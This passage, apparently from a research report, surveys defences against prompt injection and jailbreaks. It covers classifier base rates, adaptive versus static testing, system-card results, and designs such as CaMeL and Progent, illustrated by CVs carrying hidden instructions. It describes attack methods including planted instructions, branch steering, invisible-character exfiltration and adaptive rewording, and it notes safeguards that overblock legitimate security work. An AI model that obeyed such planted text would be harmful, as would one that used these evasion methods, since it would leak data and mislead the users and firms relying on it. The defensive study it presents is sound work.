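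95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless. Catching every attack would raise the share of flagged requests that are attacks to only 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, about 66% of flagged requests would be attacks.

A second check can raise the share of blocked requests that are attacks. Suppose a slower, more thorough classifier checks the 1,094 flagged requests, confirming 95% of the attacks and clearing 95% of the harmless requests. That leaves 90 attacks and 50 harmless requests, so about 64% of the final blocks are correct. The second classifier reads only about 1% of the traffic, but the system now catches 90% of attacks instead of 95%. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and a disguise that gets past one may well get past the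 other.

Akinrele and Gowda argue that developers should judge a detector by how many attacks it catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. More common metrics measure whether attacks tend to score higher than harmless text, and a detector can do well on those while missing most attacks at any threshold strict enough to use. A classifier's confidence is also a poor guide to setting the threshold, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. It may be better for a detector to pass doubtful cases to a more expensive model or a person.

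How a firm should handle a flagged request also depends on the base rate. With the hypothetical filter, suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers. Logging the request, or having a weaker model answer it, does less harm when the filter is wrong.

### Security and biology researchers

False alarms don't affect all customers equally. A bookkeeper will probably never trigger a filter for hacking or biological weapons, but a consultant who tests hospital networks or a biologist who studies dangerous viruses may trigger one every day, because their ordinary work uses the same vocabulary as the misuse these filters are meant to catch. A false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic can therefore greatly understate the rate for these customers.

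Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. If the figure was close to 5% and one session in a thousand contained an attack, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered them contained no attack. Not all of those were mistakes, because Anthropic intends to block some work that could help either attackers or defenders.

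Safeguards against hacking can also affect work unrelated to security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that they lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks unrelated to hacking, by 5.1 points. Many users had earlier thought that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent. According to paddo, the model was unchanged, but a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

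OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the model's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of previous models. OpenAI acknowledges the friction this causes honest users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. That works well enough for routine questions, but is less useful to a defender who needs the strongest model and whose attacker may face no such restriction.

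Providers can reduce the burden by choosing more carefully what to block. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs. People who defend a program usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule is a sensible compromise, but it stops the model from helping a researcher examine a medical device whose maker won't release the source code. Fable 5.1 also blocks defensive programming, such as repairing a known flaw, much less than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 does.

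#### Verified access

Verified access addresses the problem by checking the customer. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable, with strict safeguards, and as Mythos, with looser ones for vetted customers. In June 2026, it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of people who defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By November, it had expanded its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs, through which organisations can apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Security falls between these two options. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review, so customers benefit from the less restricted model but can't ask it for anything they like.

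This restores something close to a conventional permission. A classifier can use only the request, but a person reviewing an application can ask for an employer's name and confirm it. OpenAI also uses information about the customer, but to apply stricter treatment to accounts it considers higher-risk.

Verified access can be stolen or misused, like any other permission. A vetted company's key would be more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, and a dishonest employee could misuse an honest organisation's access. Vetting also favours established institutions over students and independent researchers, who find many software flaws but may have nobody to vouch for them. There is still a good case for verified access, because the alternatives are to weaken the filter for everyone or to leave defenders with a worse model than they need.

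### Results from recent system cards

A system card is a provider's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed results for prompt injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The extra safeguards in the table are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

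| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks that had worked on an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
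| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The same model's attack success rate ranges from zero to 57%, depending on the task, the attacker and the safeguards. Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, because that attacker trained on the scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker couldn't do. In that test, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

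The coding results also show that a safeguard against malicious users made honest users more vulnerable to malicious documents. The classifier that guards against hacking sent about 64% of the requests in the hardest test to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful injection came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

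On the benchmark that Gray Swan built from its public competitions, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, where attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time with 15 attempts. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's models ran with their standard misuse classifiers while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public. Google tested its newer Gemini 4 Argon with a different method, so the two results can't be compared to see how much Google's models improved.

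OpenAI's main published figure measures something different, the model's own refusal rate. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement for a single generation. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, so the finished product should block more. On prompt injection, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. The weaker result matters more to the recruitment firm because attacks on it arrive in CVs, which are outside content.

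Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's refusal test gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, without the outside classifiers. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Anthropic's 90.3% is not comparable with OpenAI's 91.5%, because Anthropic's requests are plainly malicious while OpenAI's include a jailbreak, and neither company has run the other's test.

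The reported figure for one model on one benchmark can change between cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 put the model's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0% after 15 attempts, while the later Fable 5.1 card put the same rate at 4.8%. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it.

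## How far can published defence results be trusted?

The people who build a defence usually run its first tests, often with a fixed set of known attacks. Researchers call this a static test. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence, as a real attacker can. A defence that does very well in a static test may do very badly in an adaptive one.

### Static and adaptive tests

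Suppose the recruitment firm tests a new filter on 500 published examples of CVs with hidden instructions, and the filter misses five. The attack success rate is 1%, but only for those 500 texts. An applicant whose first wording fails can try others, and needs only one that the filter misses. The filter's developer may also have trained it on the same examples or similar ones, in which case the test mostly measures how well the filter detects attacks like those it was trained on.

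A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
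|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit breakers; StruQ | 100% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
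| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a reported success rate of 2% on the static version of the same benchmark. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used several different benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, so detectors may help a firm whose dishonest applicants mostly copy their hidden text from the internet. The problem is older than language models. Researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences for image classifiers, including some published at leading conferences.

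Other tests have found gaps of different sizes. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% when attacks were static and 41.8% when they were adaptive. On a small Llama model, the increase from static to adaptive attacks was 11.5 percentage points.

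This comparison is flawed because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Comparing a defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids most of this problem. PIGuard reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time without PIGuard and 33.8% with it, so it gave no measurable protection against them.

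Defences for agents that browse the web did even worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave attackers up to ten rounds and told them how each defence worked. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 configurations.

### What a fair test has to state

An attack success rate means little unless the paper states what the attacker knew. The attacker may have the model's parameters, see only the probabilities of its possible outputs, or see only the text it produces. The attacker may also know how the defence works. The success rate against MELON, a defence that relies partly on a secret prompt, rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker had this knowledge. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know a system's design, because designs leak and attackers may be able to buy the same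 product.

Some tests give attackers more information than they would have in practice. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see each detector's confidence score, which an applicant submitting a CV doesn't see. A static test can still be informative if readers know that it is static. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt injection detectors, specifies an attacker who gets no feedback and doesn't adapt.

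The result also depends on who or what judges success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured one attack on three small open models using different automatic judges. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looked for typical refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of 50 responses only restated the request. The first judge would count these as successes because they contained no refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method where these could affect its errors.

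Researchers testing an agent should also report how far an attack had to get to count as a success. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between reaching the attacker's page, interacting with it and completing the harmful action, such as submitting sensitive information. Their 92% figure includes only completed actions. Counting every visit to the page would give a higher figure for the same attacks.

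Finally, a defence can lower the attack success rate by making an agent less useful. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to change a user's password without further help. The undefended model found the verification code and finished the task, but the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code. An agent that stops early gives attackers fewer opportunities, so it can score well on security while failing to complete its tasks.

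In the static tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 33.3% to 10.3%. But the agent also completed fewer of its user's tasks under attack, 25.5% instead of 44.5%. A fair test therefore reports how many tasks an agent completes, both under attack and in normal use. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark with adaptive attacks, found no defence that did well on both security and usefulness, although several had done so on an older benchmark.

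### How attempts add up

A defence that stops 99% of attempts gives less protection if an attacker can try again. Using the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 10% over ten independent attempts and about 63% over 100.

Repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as harmful. If these mistakes are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of recording at least one successful attack in 100 attempts.

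Real attempts are not independent, so the attacker's eventual success rate can be higher or lower than independence would predict. One reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt in a tenth of scenarios, and no chance in the rest. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had the same 1% chance. For a given average, differences between scenarios always lower the share that the attacker eventually breaks, because many of the successes fall on the same weak scenarios.

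In one of Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in 98% of scenarios. The attacker actually succeeded in 18 of 40, or 45%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to allow for these differences. If a share *R* of harmful requests withstands *n* attempts, the share that withstands a larger number *N* is roughly

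*R* × (*n* / *N*)^α

where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If 60% withstand 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 24% will withstand 1,000. The simple formula, with one chance of success for every request, would predict 0.6%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the more successful of two attacks on the first attempt could fall behind by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt rate may not identify the more dangerous attack.

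The simple formula for an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula estimates. Adaptive tests are meant to capture this.

The formula is also unreliable when an applicant sends one CV to 100 firms. If the firms use the same model and similar prompts, the hidden text will tend to work on many of them or on none. This makes it less likely that at least one firm is deceived, but more likely that many are. With a 1% chance at each firm, the expected number of deceived firms is one, whether or not the outcomes are linked.

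### Google DeepMind's adaptive test

A model's measured resistance to attack can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a November 2026 report, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an automated attacker up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios, where a query means trying one version of the attack on the model. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the attacks in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at 320. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34% to 10%. For three open models, it was at most 5% at 150 queries and 1% at 320.

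Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attacker in 87% of scenarios through 150 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, that would imply 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, at 320 queries. The actual figure was 66%. The attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 more in the next 170, even though the easiest scenarios should have been broken first. This suggests that the attacker learned as it went, but chance could explain part of the difference with so few scenarios. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives 10%, which matches the result.

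Two features of the test probably made the models look more vulnerable than they would be in practice. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safeguards outside the Gemini models and gave the attacker harmless goals. In one scenario, the attacker's goal was to make an agent that was booking a tutoring session record some health readings. A model that agrees to do this might still refuse to e-mail salary records to a stranger. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows instructions it shouldn't, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also point out that several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one.

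### How often researchers run realistic tests

Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against attacks on model behaviour, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none. These defences are a selection from a larger literature, and deciding what counts as adaptive takes judgement. When two of the researchers independently classified the same studies, they agreed less on this question than on any other.

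Only 15 (30%) of the 50 defences in the review, including those that protect privacy or verify billing, had been tested on a production service. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included tests on one. Part of this difference comes from access. Anyone with an account can attack a commercial model, but only the provider could install 30 of the 50 defences, so outside researchers can't easily test them there. Customers still can't be sure that a result from an open model in a laboratory will hold for the service they rent.

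### Rate limits, monitoring and bans

Providers can fairly object that these tests leave out much of what protects a live service. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however expensive the attack. A provider can limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious ones and ban the accounts that send them.

Bans can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

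0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

even if the attacker never gives up. But someone with ten such accounts has an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one. These numbers are invented, but determined attackers do replace their accounts. The person behind the Bangladeshi influence operation used 29 of them. A ban therefore helps most when new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

Bans do less to prevent indirect prompt injection. If a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, the requests come from the recruitment firm's account, so the provider has no attacker's account to ban. The applicant may also be able to develop the attack on another account or a similar system and send the firm only the finished version. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks developed against one web agent also worked on others without further changes. Rate limits and checks for repeated failed attempts would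 not help the firm against an attack developed elsewhere, because it would receive only one CV.

Some evidence suggests that attacks succeed less often on a live service. Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial interface, with its outside safeguards on. One automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and the researchers' own version succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. In the main test, the same model withstood attack in 1% of scenarios. However, the smaller test used different scenarios, a weaker attacker and far fewer queries, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards helped. It also didn't measure the effect of bans.

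### Why a failed attack doesn't prove robustness

When an attacker fails to break a defence, this shows only that the attacker found nothing with the methods and number of attempts available. In the Google DeepMind test, three weaker attackers had 150 queries per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, and none broke any of the 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker broke 13 with the same number of queries.

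Zero successes in 100 randomly chosen scenarios would put the true success rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence, but only for the attacker tested. A stronger attacker may succeed much more often, as the 13 successes show.

A search for attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the *MetaPI* tests, a GPT model used as the attacker had a success rate of only 29% because its own safety training made it refuse to write attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

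A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, but only if someone can define the class precisely. Zhou and colleagues include one such defence, Erase-and-Check, which guarantees detection of harmful prompts with adversarial text up to a certain length added at the end. The guarantee doesn't cover a request reworded throughout. Most defences of model behaviour have no proof, so the evidence for them has to come from attempts to break them.

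Those attempts are better evidence when the attackers are skilled, know the defence and have a reason to succeed. A paper by He and colleagues reports that their defence, RETA, held each of six adaptive attacks to a success rate below 10%. That is stronger evidence than a static test could give, but RETA's designers ran the attacks themselves, using 40 cases for each of two small models. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had also done well in their designers' tests.

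## Can system design limit the harm when a model is deceived?

Adaptive attacks have beaten most defences that rely on a model to recognise hostile text. Some designs instead assume that attacks will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary code to limit what it can do afterwards.

### The privilege rule

David C recommends that when a model reads text, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it, a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model that reads e-mails from strangers should therefore have only the tools that the firm would give a stranger.

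An applicant can send the recruitment firm a CV, but can't search its files, read other people's CVs or send e-mail in its name. Under the rule, the assistant loses those three abilities once it has read a CV.

| Action | After the model reads a CV | How the work can still get done |
|---|---|---|
| Search the firm's files | Removed | The recruiter searches, or a model that has read no CVs does |
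| Read other applicants' CVs | Removed | A fresh copy of the model, with an empty context, reads each CV |
| Choose who gets an e-mail and what it says | Removed | Ordinary code sends a standard invitation to the address on the application form |
| Score the CV | Kept | Code checks that the output is a number, then ranks the applicants |

Hidden text in a CV can no longer make the assistant look up salary records and email them to a stranger, but it can still earn the applicant an undeserved score. Strictly, the rule forbids this too, because applicants have no authority to set their own scores, but reading a CV is pointless if its contents can't affect the score.

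*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares out-of-band defences to a security model that Biba published in 1977. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the data's trust level and can't then change anything above it. This also removes the confused deputy problem, because the program has no extra authority left to misuse.

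### CaMeL

Some tasks require a model to both read untrusted text and use a powerful tool. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to find the panel chair's address in the latest e-mail about the bookkeeping post and send the chair the shortlist. Anyone can e-mail the firm about the post, so an applicant could obtain the shortlist by sending an e-mail that gives their own address as the chair's.

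Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its answer is stored under a label, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a hiring chair's address in some e-mails and send the chair a shortlist, and one of the e-mails is from an applicant who has planted instructions in it. The applicant's e-mail can't make the assistant call a different tool, but it can make the quarantined model return the applicant's address instead of the chair's, so that the assistant sends the shortlist to the applicant.

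CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was designed to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example much like this one. The privileged model sees only the recruiter's request, and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
email = get_latest_email("bookkeeping post")
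address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the panel chair's address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=shortlist)
```

The rest happens without the privileged model:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the e-mail, it attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
2. The quarantined model extracts an address. The program can require the answer to have the form of an e-mail address, which leaves no room for a paragraph of instructions.
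3. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted e-mail.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes a policy as a function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter stops here or asks the recruiter.

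In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities. They describe a piece of data so that a policy can control where the data goes, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which let a program use a particular file.

The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for simulated agents that handle work such as bank payments, messages and travel bookings. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. At those rates, the firm's assistant would fail to complete about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

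CaMeL may improve privacy for customers of a hosted model. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be a small one running on the firm's own computer. The provider of the privileged model would then see the recruiter's requests but not the e-mails or CVs.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers how businesses might use the design, recommends writing plans in a purpose-built language instead of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to check in advance where data can flow.

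### Rules for tool calls

Developers have to rebuild their agent to use CaMeL, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a check between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the recruiter's request to invite five applicants, the rules might allow the assistant to read the folder of CVs, and to send e-mail only to addresses on a list. Code checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows, so a request to search the salary records fails however persuasive the hidden text is.

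A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, does the checking. Any other change needs approval, so a model that hostile text has misled can ask for new permissions but can't grant them.

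With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. Progent's guarantee therefore did not apply in these tests, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules. When the initial rules stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

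*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents this relaxation only if whoever receives the approval request refuses it.

### Keeping applications apart

A third-party tool may be malicious, and its description can affect how the model uses other tools. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-booking app that instructs the model to overstate a competitor's fares.

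IsolateGPT gives each app its own copy of the model, much as web browsers keep websites apart. A central hub sends the user's request to the right app. Apps can exchange messages only through the hub, in a defined format and with the user's permission. If the recruitment firm added an outside calendar tool, only the calendar's copy of the model would receive the tool's description, and the tool's supplier couldn't access the CVs unless the recruiter agreed.

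In tests, IsolateGPT could do everything a comparable shared system could, and it added less than 30% overhead for about three-quarters of the queries. But isolation doesn't stop a CV from misleading the app that reads it, so that app still needs limits on its tools.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They suggest building agents for specific tasks and designing them so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any harmful action. Their six design patterns apply this restriction with varying strictness.

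| Pattern | How it works | Use in recruitment | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The recruiter types a request, and the model picks "send standard invitation" | Nothing through a CV, because the model never reads one |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Read the CVs, then e-mail a summary to the manager | Change the summary |
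| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | One model scores each CV, and code ranks the scores | Raise that CV's own score |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles results by label, without reading them | The planner writes a summary with blanks for years of experience | Put a false number in a blank |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Find the chair's address and send the shortlist | Supply a false value, which a policy may then block |
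| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | A chatbot answers applicants' questions about vacancies | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

One case study is a CV-screening assistant. The simplest safe version ranks CVs by how closely their text matches the job's requirements, without showing them to a language model. Recruiters would probably also want a summary of the best candidates, but a model would have to read the top-ranked CVs to write one, and an applicant can get a CV ranked among them by copying phrases from the public job advertisement.

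The map-reduce version is more flexible. Each model turns one CV into fixed fields, such as years of experience, or into a score. An applicant can inflate their own result, as they could by lying in an ordinary CV, but can't lower anyone else's. The drawback is that no model compares two CVs directly.

### What the guarantees cover

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. *Control-flow integrity* means that the plan alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values passed to those tools or used to choose between branches of the plan. Separating the planner from untrusted data guarantees control-flow integrity. CaMeL's policies add some data-flow security by restricting where untrusted values may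 go, but they can't verify that a value is true.

Suppose the plan is to invite every applicant with a bookkeeping qualification and reject the rest. Hidden text can't add a third action, but it can make the quarantined model report that an applicant has the qualification when they don't. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In a test on agents that operate a computer through screenshots, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan allowed the agent to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement.

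Planning in advance is also harder for such agents, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Policies are little help because a click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

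The tags can be wrong as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal language that can express CaMeL's design, that changing untrusted data can't affect any value marked as trusted. CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully provide this guarantee, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), because it can miss the influence of untrusted data through a branch the program didn't take. For example, a program might set "qualified" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the CV mentions a certificate. If the CV doesn't mention one, "qualified" stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, although the CV determined its value. The tags also depend on the system correctly identifying who wrote each text. If the recruiter pastes a paragraph from an applicant's e-mail into a request, the system will treat the paragraph as the recruiter's own words.

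None of these designs stops hostile text from corrupting an answer. A CV could lead the assistant to write a false summary, and the recruiter could reject a better candidate because of it, even though every tool call was legitimate. Shi and colleagues say Progent is not meant to prevent such attacks, or attacks that misuse an action the task requires.

Tasks are hard to express when their next step depends on untrusted text, as when a recruiter asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest e-mail requests. CaMeL's planner would have to write the program without seeing the e-mail. Progent can let the agent read the e-mail first, but may then have to ask someone to approve extra permissions. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem for these defences, because the current solution is to ask the user.

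### Human approval

Asking the user for approval works well if the user is alert. When a person reviewed Progent's rules and every expansion of them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never approve unsafe rules, such as one letting an agent send money to any recipient.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when reviewers are tired. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If a recruiter gets 20 approval requests a day and one in a thousand is hostile, hostile requests will arrive ten working weeks apart on average, and by then the recruiter may be approving everything out of habit. Systems should therefore ask for approval rarely. Progent does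 fairly well here, since only 6% of changes to its rules needed approval.

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action when the request looks ordinary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that hides confidential information in an e-mail using invisible characters, and a coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package, which the developer then installs when the program fails.

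Hostile text can influence an approval request written by the model, so ordinary code should fill in the real recipient and attachments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data as CaMeL does could make human checks more effective. A recruiter who learns that the chair's address came from a stranger's e-mail is more likely to spot the attack than one who is asked only whether to send the shortlist.

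### Tests of defences outside the model

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from static tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that work outside the model and found that none had faced the kind of independent, adaptive testing that exposed weaknesses in model-based defences. They then tested Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to persuade the rule-writing model to allow it. They used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and repeated the experiment three times.

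| Application | Attack success, no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%; 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%; 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%; 28.5% |

On average, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Attacks on the office tasks failed even without a defence, so those tasks don't measure security. Excluding them, the averages are about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% for the adaptive attack.

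The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the mild wording meant to persuade the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task in this test, and the agent completed far fewer tasks than before. Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model probably wrote poor rules.

The study didn't test CaMeL or the other five defences, stronger models, or attacks optimised with access to the model's parameters. It also left out attacks that use only the actions the rules already allow. That omission matters to the recruitment firm because its assistant must be allowed to score CVs and write to applicants. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same approach, but they describe their result as one preliminary data point.

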